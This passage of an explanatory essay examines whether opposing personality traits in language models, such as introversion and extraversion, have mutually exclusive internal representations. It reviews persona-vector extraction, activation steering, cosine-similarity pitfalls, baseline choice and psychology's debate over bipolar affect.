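# Whether opposing personality traits have mutually exclusive representations inside language models

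## Traits, activations and steering: the background

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A sentence or two of instruction can change the personality the text seems to have. Many of these personalities come in opposed pairs: introverted and extraverted, agreeable and hostile, power-seeking and power-rejecting. How a model encodes both traits in a pair is a question in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. The model might encode them as opposite values of a single quantity, in which case it could not be in both states at once. It might also encode them as separate things that seldom occur together, or that share most of their computations.

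In *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024) gave a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) describing it as deeply introverted, reserved and fond of solitude. They gave the same model another system prompt describing it as highly extroverted and eager to meet people. Such prompts visibly change the model's responses. When asked for advice on entering a new market, the model laid out a strategy if it had no personality prompt, but gave a stammering suggestion to start small if it had a prompt for shyness.

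A model uses the same weights whether it is prompted to act introverted or extraverted. Only the prompt differs, and this changes the activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each token. With a way to score personality and a way to read activations, a researcher can measure whether the introverted activations are a mirror image of the extraverted ones, and whether both patterns could be present in the same answer.

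### What personality means for a language model

A language model's traits are stable tendencies in how it responds, measured by scoring its outputs. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) call these traits "synthetic" to distinguish them from human ones. Measuring them does not assume that the model has any inner experience.

Most of the work uses the Big Five, the standard scheme in personality psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has two poles; for example, extraversion runs from introverted to extraverted, agreeableness from hostile to agreeable, and neuroticism from calm to anxious. Psychologists treat the traits as continuous scales, with most people somewhere in the middle.

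The oldest way to score a model's personality is to give it a questionnaire written for people. Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two of these, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. In a typical item, the model rates its agreement with "I see myself as someone who is talkative" on a scale from A to E. The researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer. They repeated each test 1,250 times with different wordings and invented biographies, to see whether the scores were reliable (consistent across items) and valid (related to other measures of the same trait). The evidence for both was stronger in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. The BFI-2, a revised inventory with 60 items that splits the five traits into 15 facets, appears in recent work such as *Psychological Concept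 Neurons* (2026).

A good questionnaire score may not carry over to ordinary writing. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, argue that multiple-choice tests can bias the evaluation, so they built a set of 180,000 open-ended questions about concrete situations. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, keep the questionnaire items but have the model respond in free text. A separate model, called a judge (here GPT-4), then rates the trait in each response from 1 to 5. They chose this method because a model's reports about itself are often unreliable.

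Several studies use the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or choices (introversion or extraversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving). Its reliability and validity are poor, its categories are not independent of one another, and it predicts little about behaviour. It remains popular with people who study language models, perhaps because sixteen labels make a simple classification problem. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) treats a sixty-item version this way. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses introvert and extravert from the same scheme as one of its opposed pairs.

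Under both schemes, a model cannot score as having two opposing traits, whatever its internal representations. Myers-Briggs assigns one letter or the other. The Big Five allows a middle, but it also records the two poles as one number, so agreeing that one is quiet lowers the extraversion score. A model that agreed with both "talkative" and "quiet" would therefore score at the midpoint, the same as a model with no tendency either way.

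### Activations, neurons and weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer for a given token is called an activation. In Llama 3 8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers.

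Inside each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward network consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. Deng and colleagues count a neuron as active when its output is above zero. Weights are the learned numbers used in these sums and in the rest of the model's calculations. After training they stay the same whatever the prompt, whereas the model computes new activations for every token.

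An opposition between traits could therefore appear in the direction of the activations, in which neurons fire, or in which weights the behaviour depends on. A result for one of these may not hold for the others, because a direction can spread across all 4,096 numbers without any single neuron representing the trait, and two behaviours can depend on the same weights while producing very different activations.

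Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and take the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3). To find their dot product, we multiply matching entries and add the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and they point in almost the same direction. The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) is 0, which means they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (−3, −4) it is −1, which means they are antipodal, or exactly opposite. Length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so (3, 4) and (−6, −8) also give −1.

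Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, unlike two in a plane, nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a modest negative value would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Activations are not random, though. Those from a single model tend to have a large part in common whatever the text is about, so the cosine between two raw activations can be high for reasons unrelated to personality. Researchers therefore subtract another vector from the activations before comparing them, and the choice of vector greatly affects the result.

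### Extracting a persona vector

Much of the recent work follows a pipeline from *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's summary of a paper by Chen and colleagues. The pipeline takes a trait's name and a plain-language description of it, and produces a persona vector, or trait vector, which is a direction in activation space associated with that trait. Anthropic concentrated on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), and also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. It used two open models, with seven and eight billion weights.

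Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, use empathy as a worked example in the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had another model write five pairs of system prompts. In one pair, the positive prompt asks for compassion and attentive listening, and the negative prompt asks for detachment and for dismissing the person's emotions as irrelevant. They also generated 40 questions that would bring out empathy, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Asking every question under each of the ten prompts gave 400 responses.

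Models do not always do as instructed, so the next step is to filter their responses. Karny and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rate the empathy in each response from 0 to 100, then kept responses to positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to negative prompts that scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) also requires a score of at least 50 for coherence. A model may also refuse to write the positive examples, which leaves the standard method with nothing to average. This happened in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), which tried to extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

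The remaining steps are arithmetic. For each response that passes, the researchers average the activations over its tokens at a given layer, which leaves one vector per response. They average those vectors within each group and subtract:

v = (average activation, positive group) − (average activation, negative group)

The calculation gives a vector for every layer. People usually use one from near the middle of the model, where steering has tended to work best.

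The scale varies a good deal between studies. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses 20 questions and five prompts on each side, and samples every combination five times, for 500 candidate responses per group. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to 275 characters and then to 240 traits, in models with up to 70 billion weights.

A less obvious difference between methods is which activations they subtract. Anthropic describes its contrast as evil against non-evil, a trait against its absence. Wu and Henriksson write negative prompts for the opposite trait, contrasting evil with good and humorous with serious. Allbert and colleagues subtract the activations that neutral prompts produce, and "introverted" and "extroverted" each get their own vector. Subtracting one pole from the other, called contrastive extraction, removes whatever the two share and makes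 the introversion vector the extraversion vector with its sign flipped. Because the subtraction guarantees this result, such a vector cannot be evidence that the poles are opposites, though it may be very useful.

### Steering and the judge's score

A persona vector can serve as a gauge. The dot product of a new activation with the vector indicates how far the activation points along the trait, and Anthropic uses this to watch for personality shifts during a conversation or over the course of training. That is only a correlation. To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations and look at what the model writes, a procedure called steering:

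new activation = old activation + α × v

The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering. At zero the model runs as usual, a positive value pushes it towards the trait, and a negative value pushes it in the opposite direction. When Anthropic added the evil vector, the model began to write about unethical acts, which is evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour.

Pushing too hard degrades the model's text. Hoppe and colleagues discard any setting that raises perplexity (roughly, how improbable the text is under a language model) by more than half. Allbert and colleagues, whose formula replaces the component along the trait direction instead of simply adding to it, found that only coefficients from 1.3 to 1.4 were usable and that higher ones produced garbled text. Coefficients from different papers are not comparable. Wu and Henriksson multiply the raw difference vector by 2,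 whereas Lu and colleagues scale theirs to the typical size of an activation, so the same α can push much harder in one experiment than in another.

To measure the effect, the experimenter generates responses at several values of α and has a judge score each from 0 to 100 for the trait. Zeng and colleagues, for example, increase α from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 and report the difference in score between the two ends. The starting score should also be reported, because a model that already scores 95 for conscientiousness can gain only five points. Zeng and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against human ratings. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b instead and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits, finding curves of similar shape. This is reasonable support for using its scores to read trends, but the comparison does not cover the other fifty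 traits in their inventory.

The 0 to 100 scale also doesn't distinguish the opposite of a trait from its absence. A score near 0 for extraversion means that the judge found no extraversion. The response may be introverted, or it may show neither trait, as a recipe would. Showing that steering has produced introversion requires a second score, for introversion.

### Traits as sliders

Many tools treat a trait as a slider with two ends. Hoppe and colleagues, whose paper has "personality sliders" in its title, use a positive coefficient for the high end of a Big Five trait and a negative one for the low end. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) creates characters low in conscientiousness by negating the vector for high conscientiousness. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) recommends steering for personalisation partly because steering strength, like people's preferences, can be increased, decreased or inverted.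 *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) describes a box of physical sliders, one for each of five personality dimensions, but its system uses another model to rewrite the chatbot's text and doesn't change activations.

Consumer products have similar controls. In December 2025 OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to ChatGPT, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the "less" setting for warmth gives a more emotionally neutral tone, so this control runs from neutral to warm rather than from cold to warm.

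Subtracting a trait vector, as *Persona Non Grata* does, also assumes that moving away from one pole, past the neutral point, leads to the other. If a model encodes conscientiousness and carelessness as separate features, subtracting the first might only make the model less conscientious, without adding carelessness. Researchers can look for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into parts. In safety work, Anthropic found that subtracting a persona vector could reverse an unwanted personality change after training, though this somewhat reduced the model's general abilities. Whether subtracting "evil" also adds anything good depends on how the model represents good and evil.

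## What "opposing" and "mutually exclusive" can mean

Logicians since Aristotle have distinguished two kinds of opposition. Contradictories are a statement and its denial, such as "this response seeks power" and "this response does not seek power". Exactly one of them must be true. Contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither.

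Contraries such as black and white exclude each other only in the same place, at the same time and in the same respect. A Dalmatian can have both colors because they are on different parts of its coat. Similarly, a language model's response can have hundreds of tokens, and can be gregarious in one sentence and withdrawn in the next.

Introverted and extraverted are contraries, which means that something can be neither, as a recipe for lentil soup is. A person near the middle of the Big Five extraversion scale isn't clearly either. Power-seeking and power-rejecting are also contraries, since the recipe contains no request for authority and no refusal of it. But every response is either power-seeking or not power-seeking, and none can be both in the same respect, whatever the model computes, so no experiment is needed to show that these two labels are mutually exclusive.

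A trait's name often doesn't make clear which kind of opposite a researcher has in mind. Aristotle pointed out in *On Interpretation* that the denials of two contraries can both be true of the same subject, so "not evil" does not imply "kind". A train timetable, for example, is neither. Anthropic's contrast between evil and non-evil allows such neutral cases on the negative side, whereas Wu and Henriksson's contrast between evil and good does not. The two subtractions could therefore produce different vectors under the same name, and steering away from "evil" might lead to kindness with one and blandness with the other.

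### One dimension or two

Two traits can be contraries without being opposite ends of one quantity. Red and green exclude each other in the same place, but green is not a negative amount of red. By 1999 psychologists had argued for over 40 years about whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings are opposite ends of one dimension or each have their own. *Culture, gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect* (Yik, 2007) defines the first view, called bipolar, as the view that the two are oppositely scored aspects of the same underlying variable. Much of the support for separate dimensions came from questionnaires. Bradburn, in 1969, and others found that ratings of the two kinds of feeling were only weakly correlated, when one might expect opposites to correlate at −1.

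Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, replied that this expectation was wrong, because bipolarity does not predict a single fixed correlation. Take temperature, which is surely one dimension. Let hotness count the degrees above some mild temperature and coldness the degrees below it. Whenever one is above zero, the other is zero, so a plot of one against the other is shaped like an L instead of a falling diagonal. If temperature B has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then:

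hotness = max(B, 0)

coldness = max(−B, 0)

Each has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a variance of about 0.341. Their product is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159, and their correlation is −0.159 / 0.341 = −0.467. Russell and Carroll give the same figure for error-free ratings of opposite feelings when each scale starts at neutral.

The correlation changes if the dimension is divided in other ways. *Supplement A* to *Testing bipolarity* (Barchard, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates several of these, all with perfect opposites measured without error. The correlation is −0.36 if one variable covers the top 10% of the dimension and the other covers the remaining 90%, −0.33 if each covers 40% with a gap between them, and −0.88 if each covers 80% so that they overlap in the middle.

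A scale with one pole at each end brings the correlation back to −1, but only because it assumes the poles are opposites. In their later reply to critics, *The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (1999), Russell and Carroll recommend such scales for everyday use but call them inappropriate for studies that test bipolarity.

The critics, Watson and Tellegen (1999, *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect*), agreed that pleasant and unpleasant are bipolar but argued that this is compatible with independence. Their independent dimensions, "positive affect" and "negative affect", combined pleasantness with activation, which runs from sleepy to aroused. Enthusiasm is pleasant and activated, and nervousness is unpleasant and activated. Written as (pleasantness, activation), these states are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 + 1 = 0, so they are at right angles. Russell and Carroll accepted the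 algebra but insisted that no single pair of variables can be both opposite and independent. In this example, the independent pair is enthusiasm and nervousness, which is a different pair from the opposites, pleasant and unpleasant.

This arithmetic applies to activation vectors. Introverted and extraverted responses may both contain a lot about parties and other people, which would give their vectors a shared component. If that component is half as long as the difference between the two vectors, the vectors will be at right angles, even if they are exact opposites in everything else.

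Cacioppo and Berntson (1994), in *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space*, had meanwhile moved the argument from ratings to the processes that produce them. They proposed separate processes for positive and negative evaluation that can change in three ways. In reciprocal activation, one rises as the other falls. In independent activation, only one changes. In joint activation, both rise or both fall. They thought the useful question was when each pattern occurs.

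*The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components* (Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson, 1999) illustrates this with the arm. The biceps bends the arm and the triceps straightens it. The arm can't do both at once, so it moves along one dimension, but the brain controls the two muscles separately and can tense both, which stiffens the arm. An observer who records only the elbow's angle can't tell a stiff arm from a relaxed one. Similarly, indifference and strong ambivalence can produce the same middling response.

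They also cite an experiment in which rats tasted sugar mixed with bitter quinine. The rats alternated between vigorous facial movements of acceptance and rejection. Cacioppo and colleagues concede that joint activation is uncommon, since most photographs in a standard set of several hundred produced the reciprocal pattern. Russell and Carroll did not assume that their dimensions matched the biological mechanisms. Bipolar reports can coexist with separate mechanisms, as they do in the arm.

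Psychologists still disagreed about whether a person can feel happy and sad at once. Russell and Carroll (1999) argued that this was impossible. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) tested the claim with a question format that Carroll and Russell had designed. Participants first said whether they felt happy, and rated how strongly only if they said yes. They answered separate questions about sadness. Among cinemagoers, 10% of those surveyed before the film *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy set partly in a concentration camp, reported both feelings, compared with 44% of those surveyed afterwards. Among students, the share was 16% on a typical day and 54% on the day they moved out of their dormitories. For graduation, the shares were 20% on a typical day and 50% on the day itself. Reports of other opposed pairs, such as calm and tense, did not rise,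 so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the results well.

*Testing bipolarity*, whose authors include Russell and Carroll, accepts that the two parts of a bipolar dimension can overlap. Happy and sad could then occur together and still be opposites. Keeping the bipolar view in this way means giving up mutual exclusion. The view can still be tested, because within the overlap one variable falls as the other rises. A single dimension would allow mild happiness with mild sadness, but not intense happiness with intense sadness.

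### Five claims about a model

"Opposing traits have mutually exclusive representations" could mean at least five things about a language model. Here they are for introversion and extraversion:

1. Antipodal directions: at a given layer, the vectors for the two poles have a cosine similarity of −1. Each vector is the average activation under one pole minus a neutral baseline, the average activation from responses with no instruction to show either pole.
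2. Exclusive features: the model has one feature for each pole, the features' directions are not antipodal, and no token has both features above zero.
3. Disjoint neurons: the neurons that carry introversion and the neurons that carry extraversion have no member in common. A neuron carries a pole if its output moves away from its neutral value when the model shows that pole, and if switching it off weakens the pole.
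4. Disjoint weights: the weights that introversion needs, beyond those that ordinary text needs, have no member in common with the weights that extraversion needs.
5. Exclusive expression: no prompt or steering setting produces a coherent response that scores high for both poles when a judge scores each one separately.

The features must not be antipodal because sparse autoencoders usually allow a feature's strength to be zero or positive, never negative. Such an autoencoder needs two features to describe one signed direction, one for each half, and these are never active together, so a single dimension also produces the L shape. The definition of disjoint weights excludes the weights for ordinary text because expressing either pole requires grammar, and the claim would otherwise be false of any model that writes sentences.

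### How the claims bear on one another

Claims about exclusive features and exclusive expression concern whether two things can occur together. Claims about directions, neurons and weights concern how the poles are laid out inside the model, and none of these alone implies that the poles can't occur together.

Antipodal directions come closest to mutual exclusivity. An activation has a single component along any line, and that component cannot be both positive and negative. If a trait depended only on this component, a model could not be introverted and extraverted on the same token. But a cosine of −1 between the two trait vectors does not show that the trait depends only on this component, because the vectors are averages.

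Suppose a model has separate lively and quiet features, with activations written as (lively, quiet). Extraverted responses average (1, 0) and introverted ones average (0, 1). If neutral responses show neither feature, the baseline is (0, 0) and the two pole vectors are at right angles. If half the neutral responses are lively and half are quiet, the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are antipodal. So two separate features that never fire together can produce pole vectors that are antipodal or at right angles, depending on the neutral responses.

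Orthogonal directions, those at right angles, are separable, meaning that steering along one doesn't change the activation's component along the other. They aren't necessarily mutually exclusive. If extraversion is (1, 0) and introversion is (0, 1), the activation (1, 1) has both. The two traits would be exclusive only if activations stayed on the axes, which the angle between the directions doesn't determine. Two directions can therefore have a cosine similarity of 0 while their strengths, measured over many responses, correlate at −0.467.

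Within one set of neuron outputs, two traits cannot have antipodal directions and also use disjoint neurons. For example, if the outputs of four neurons shift by (2, −1, 0, 3) from neutral when the model is extraverted, the antipodal shift for introversion is (−2, 1, 0, −3), which involves the same three neurons with opposite signs. Shifts in disjoint neurons, such as (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), always have a dot product of zero, while antipodal shifts have a negative one.

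The conflict is weaker when researchers compare directions in the residual stream with neurons in the feed-forward network. One neuron might add (1, 0) to the residual stream when it fires, and another might add (−1, 0). The directions would then be antipodal and the neurons disjoint. Whether neurons appear disjoint also depends on how active neurons are counted. Deng and colleagues count a neuron as active when its output is above zero, so a neuron that outputs 2 for one pole and −2 for the other would be assigned only to the first, although its output changes for both.

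Disjoint sets of neurons can be active at the same time, since a transformer computes every neuron in a feed-forward layer for each token, and activity in one set doesn't have to suppress the other. They can also depend on the same weights. If the introversion neurons and the extraversion neurons both take input from the same attention layer, both poles depend on that layer's weights. Two poles can also share a neuron but depend on disjoint weights, because a neuron has thousands of incoming and outgoing weights and each pole could depend on a different few of them.

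The two poles can also share weights and still have opposite representations. A weight of 2 turns an input of 1 into 2 and an input of −1 into −2, so a single weight can serve both ends of an antipodal pair. Poles that use disjoint sets of weights can still contribute to the same response, because the full model contains both sets.

The traits a model can express in one response are only indirect evidence of how it represents them. A response can alternate between traits from token to token, as the rats did with sugar and quinine, so it could show both even if their directions were antipodal or their features were mutually exclusive. Conversely, a model might never show both traits in one response even though both features are active, if the stronger one always determines the next word. Exclusive expression would imply exclusive features only if a feature showed in the text whenever it was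 active.

Apparent mutual exclusivity can also be an artefact of the scoring. If a scale records both poles as one number, as the Big Five does, no response can score high for both. Separate scores avoid this, provided the judge treats 0 as the absence of the trait, but people don't always read scales that way. Larsen and colleagues describe a study in which Carroll and Russell gave participants a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the points between. All of them gave the lowest unlabelled point a negative word such as "sad", and most put neutral near the middle. A judge with the same habit would lower a response's extraversion score for every introverted remark, so the extraversion and introversion scores would again behave like a single scale.

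The table lists the observations that would support or refute each claim. A single sound counterexample can refute any of the four claims that contain "no" or "never", but confirming cases cannot prove them, however many there are.

| Claim | What researchers would observe if it were true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Antipodal directions | The two pole vectors have a cosine similarity of −1, within sampling error, for any reasonable choice of neutral responses | A cosine clearly above −1 that sampling error cannot explain |
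| Exclusive features | Steering with each feature strengthens its own pole; the directions are not antipodal; the two are never above zero on the same token, even in text that mixes the poles | A token with both features above zero, or evidence that the two are halves of one signed direction |
| Disjoint neurons | Switching off the neurons for one pole leaves the other intact, and no neuron appears in both sets | A neuron whose output shifts under both poles and whose removal weakens both |
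| Disjoint weights | Removing the weights specific to one pole leaves the other pole and ordinary text intact, and the two sets have a Jaccard overlap of 0 | Weights that both poles need and ordinary text does not |
| Exclusive expression | Separate scores for the two poles are never both high, even when prompts and steering try to produce both | One coherent response that scores high for both poles |

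## Are opposing traits opposite directions?

Contrastive extraction can't show whether introversion and extraversion are opposite directions, because subtracting each pole from the other always gives two vectors with a cosine of −1. The same method would also give opposite vectors for cheese and trains, even though they aren't opposites.

*Persona Non Grata* gets its Big Five directions this way, using 200 pairs of sentences for each trait. The two sentences in each pair are similar in length, topic and structure. The cosine between carelessness and conscientiousness would be −1 in any model, however carefully the pairs are matched.

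A fair test measures each pole from a neutral baseline. Let E, I and N be the average activations over extraverted, introverted and neutral responses:

a = E − N

b = I − N

This arithmetic doesn't force a and b to be opposites, so we can learn something about the model from their cosine. But the cosine depends heavily on what the two poles have in common.

### The shared component

Let t be half the sum of a and b, and let p be half their difference. Then:

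a = t + p

b = t − p

The vector t is the shared component, such as talk about parties or the fact of playing a character, and p contains the difference between the poles. If the poles are equally far from neutral, t and p are at right angles, and the cosine between a and b depends only on their lengths:

cosine = (|t|² − |p|²) / (|t|² + |p|²)

If t has length 3 and p has length 1, the cosine between the poles is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. If the lengths are equal, the cosine is 0. If t has length 1 and p has length 3, it is −0.8. The poles are exactly opposite along p in all three cases, but someone who saw only the cosines would call them similar, independent or opposed.

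Any two vectors can be written as t + p and t − p, even those for unrelated concepts such as cheese and trains, so the opposition in p is not a discovery. A researcher can learn something by measuring the length of t relative to p. If the two poles are equally far from neutral, their cosine is −1 only when t is zero, which puts neutral exactly halfway along the straight line between them.

### When the baseline describes the other pole

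Feng, Zhao and colleagues (*PERSONA*, 2026) extracted a separate vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of the ten poles of the Big Five. They call the poles of extraversion "outgoing" and "solitary", and those of openness "inventive" and "consistent". Following Anthropic's pipeline, they subtracted the model's activations under prompts that suppress a pole from its activations under prompts that elicit it.

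Feng and colleagues compared all ten vectors and found strong negative cosines between opposed poles, which they took as confirmation that these poles are antithetical. Contrastive extraction can't provide evidence of this, and giving each pole its own vector doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the vectors start from suppressing prompts, which may not be neutral.

For "consistent", which here means attached to routine and tradition, the published eliciting prompt calls for established methods and familiar solutions. The suppressing prompt calls for novel, unconventional ones, and so describes the inventive pole. The "consistent" vector is therefore roughly consistent minus inventive. If the prompts for "inventive" follow the same pattern, its vector is roughly inventive minus consistent, and the two vectors will be near opposites regardless of how the model represents the traits.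 The prompts for other poles may be closer to neutral, though.

The effect can be large even if suppressing prompts move the model only part of the way to the other pole. If they move it a fraction f of the way there from neutral, the two vectors become (1 − f)t + (1 + f)p and (1 − f)t − (1 + f)p. This shrinks the shared component, t, and enlarges the difference, p. The table gives the cosines for two poles whose vectors have a cosine of 0.8 when measured from neutral (t has length 3 and p has length 1).

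| Where the suppressing prompts take the model | Cosine between the two pole vectors |
|---|---|
| Neutral (f = 0) | 0.8 |
| Halfway to the other pole (f = 0.5) | 0 |
| Most of the way (f = 0.8) | −0.8 |
| The other pole (f = 1) | −1 |

A strong negative cosine between opposed poles is therefore weak evidence unless the baseline prompts are known not to affect the trait. Such cosines also occur between poles of different traits; for example, Feng and colleagues report −0.714 for calm and careless.

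### How much do opposed poles share?

The best measurements against a neutral baseline come from ethics. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) compared Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They gave moral dilemmas to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For the neutral baseline, they told the models only to make a decision and give reasons. In the other prompts, they defined one of the two frameworks and told the models to apply it. They subtracted the neutral activations from those for each framework to get two vectors, then split these into a shared component and a difference, as above.

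The difference accounted for 5–8% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.84 to 0.90. At every layer, the shared component had at least six times the squared length of the difference.

To identify what the frameworks shared, Xu and Sun computed one vector from an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one, and another from an irrelevant paragraph as long as the definitions. The shared component was closer to the first vector, so they conclude that it mainly represents a request to apply some ethical framework.

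Because the Kantian and utilitarian vectors were nearly parallel, adding either one had much the same effect on how far responses applied each framework, which a judge scored from 0 to 1. At the stronger of the two doses, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in between 5% and 31% of pairs, although in Qwen most of those also matched the response without steering. Steering with one vector instead of the other changed the scores by at most 0.05, even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty. Prompting for one framework instead of the other changed them by 0.74 to 0.98 on average, so the models could tell the frameworks apart despite the similar vectors. A high cosine similarity between introversion and extraversion vectors would be equally poor evidence that a model confuses those traits.

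Kantian and utilitarian reasoning compete, but they aren't opposites, and they often recommend the same action. Xu and Sun also tested a pair closer to the subject, an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. These vectors shared much less than the ethical ones. Each moved responses towards its own tone, and at double strength the two together produced 25% to 40% as much separation as prompting did. A smaller shared component lowers the cosine, but the cosine is negative only if that component is shorter than the difference.

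This seems to be the only antonym pair that anyone has compared in this way, and a tone is narrower than a personality trait. No one appears to have published the cosine between introversion and extraversion, or between the poles of any other Big Five trait, with each pole measured from neutral. The vectors that Allbert and colleagues made by subtracting neutral prompts from each pole could be used to calculate these cosines.

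Such a measurement probably includes a large shared component. In three larger models, Lu and colleagues found that the direction along which activations varied most between characters ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to analysts and reviewers. The models' default Assistant character was near the analyst end, within 3% of the full range. On the next nine directions, it was much nearer the middle. Subtracting the Assistant's activations from those of nearly any character therefore leaves a shift away from the Assistant along the first direction, and a shy character and a sociable one would both have it.

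A different neutral prompt could remove the part of the shared component that comes from role-playing. The model could play an ordinary person who is neither shy nor outgoing, so that the baseline includes role-playing, as both poles do. The remaining shared component would then have more to do with sociability. This comparison would be stricter but would answer a slightly different question, since the baseline would no longer be the model's usual behaviour.

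A chatbot's usual behaviour is also far from the middle of many traits. Feng and colleagues' judge gave Qwen2.5-7B 90.8 out of 100 for compassion before any steering. This can bring the cosine between opposing trait vectors closer to zero. In a simple example, the compassionate pole is at 1 on a line, the self-interested pole is at −1, and both differ from neutral by 0.3 in some other respect. If neutral is at 0, the vectors from neutral to the poles are (1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3), with a cosine of −0.83. If neutral is at 0.9, they are (0.1, 0.3) and (−1.9, 0.3), and the cosine is only −0.16. The poles haven't moved, but the compassion vector is now so short that the other difference makes up most of it.

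*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares the poles of sentiment, political leaning and depression without a baseline. It tests three models with 2 to 9 billion weights, using 100 contrasting pairs of sentences for each concept. Each pole is represented by a group of directions that account for most of the activations, instead of a single vector. The two poles of a concept overlapped by about 0.50 to 0.67, on a scale from 0 (the groups are at right angles) to 1 (they are the same). Different concepts overlapped less, with about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning and 0.34 for sentiment and depression.

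These figures suggest that opposite poles have a lot in common, but they don't measure whether the poles are also opposed. The overlap is an average of squared cosines, and squaring removes the sign, so a direction and its opposite count as identical. The formula also uses activations without first subtracting an average, so the part common to all of a model's activations can raise the overlap.

The same paper also reports that, for sentiment in the two Gemma models, the ten main directions computed from positive and negative sentences together contained at least 95% of the vector from negative to positive. The ten computed from either pole alone contained only about 10%. A method that looks at the main directions of only one pole would therefore miss most of the difference between the poles.

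### Centring, noise and reused responses

Some researchers subtract the average of all their trait vectors instead of a neutral baseline, which is called centring. This creates negative cosines by itself. Take k vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Subtracting their average changes every dot product from 0 to −1/k and every squared length from 1 to 1 − 1/k, so:

cosine after centring = −1 / (k − 1)

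With ten vectors this is about −0.11, which is easy to mistake for mild antagonism. With two it is −1, because subtracting their average from each leaves a vector p and its opposite, −p, the same result as contrastive extraction.

Lu and colleagues centred between 377 and 463 character vectors, depending on the model, so this effect was below 0.003 and they could ignore it. However many vectors there are, centring also makes their positions along any direction average to zero. Unless all the positions are zero, some must be on each side, so every direction the analysis finds will have two ends to name.

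In Gemma 2 27B, the third most important direction had archaeologists and collectors at one end and teachers and tutors at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively labelled it "solitary" to "relational", which sounds like introversion and extraversion. The grouping of the characters is a real finding, since nothing in the method puts archaeologists with collectors, but the existence of an opposite end is not. Neither of the other two models had a close counterpart in third place. Qwen's third direction seemed to run from empathetic to blunt, with caregivers at one end and hackers at the other.

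In a repeat of the analysis with 240 traits, the main direction had conscientious, methodical and calm at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. Traits at opposite ends of this direction, such as calm and mercurial, don't necessarily have opposite vectors. If one vector has a cosine of 0.5 with some direction and another has a cosine of −0.5, the cosine between the two vectors could be anything from −1 to 0.5.

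Noise has a different effect, pulling cosines towards zero. A trait vector is an average over a limited number of responses, so it contains some random error, and in thousands of dimensions this error is nearly at right angles to everything else. It makes the vector longer without adding to its dot product with the other pole's vector. The standard correction uses each vector's reliability, which is the cosine to be expected between two estimates of the same vector from separate samples:

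corrected cosine = measured cosine / √(reliability of a × reliability of b)

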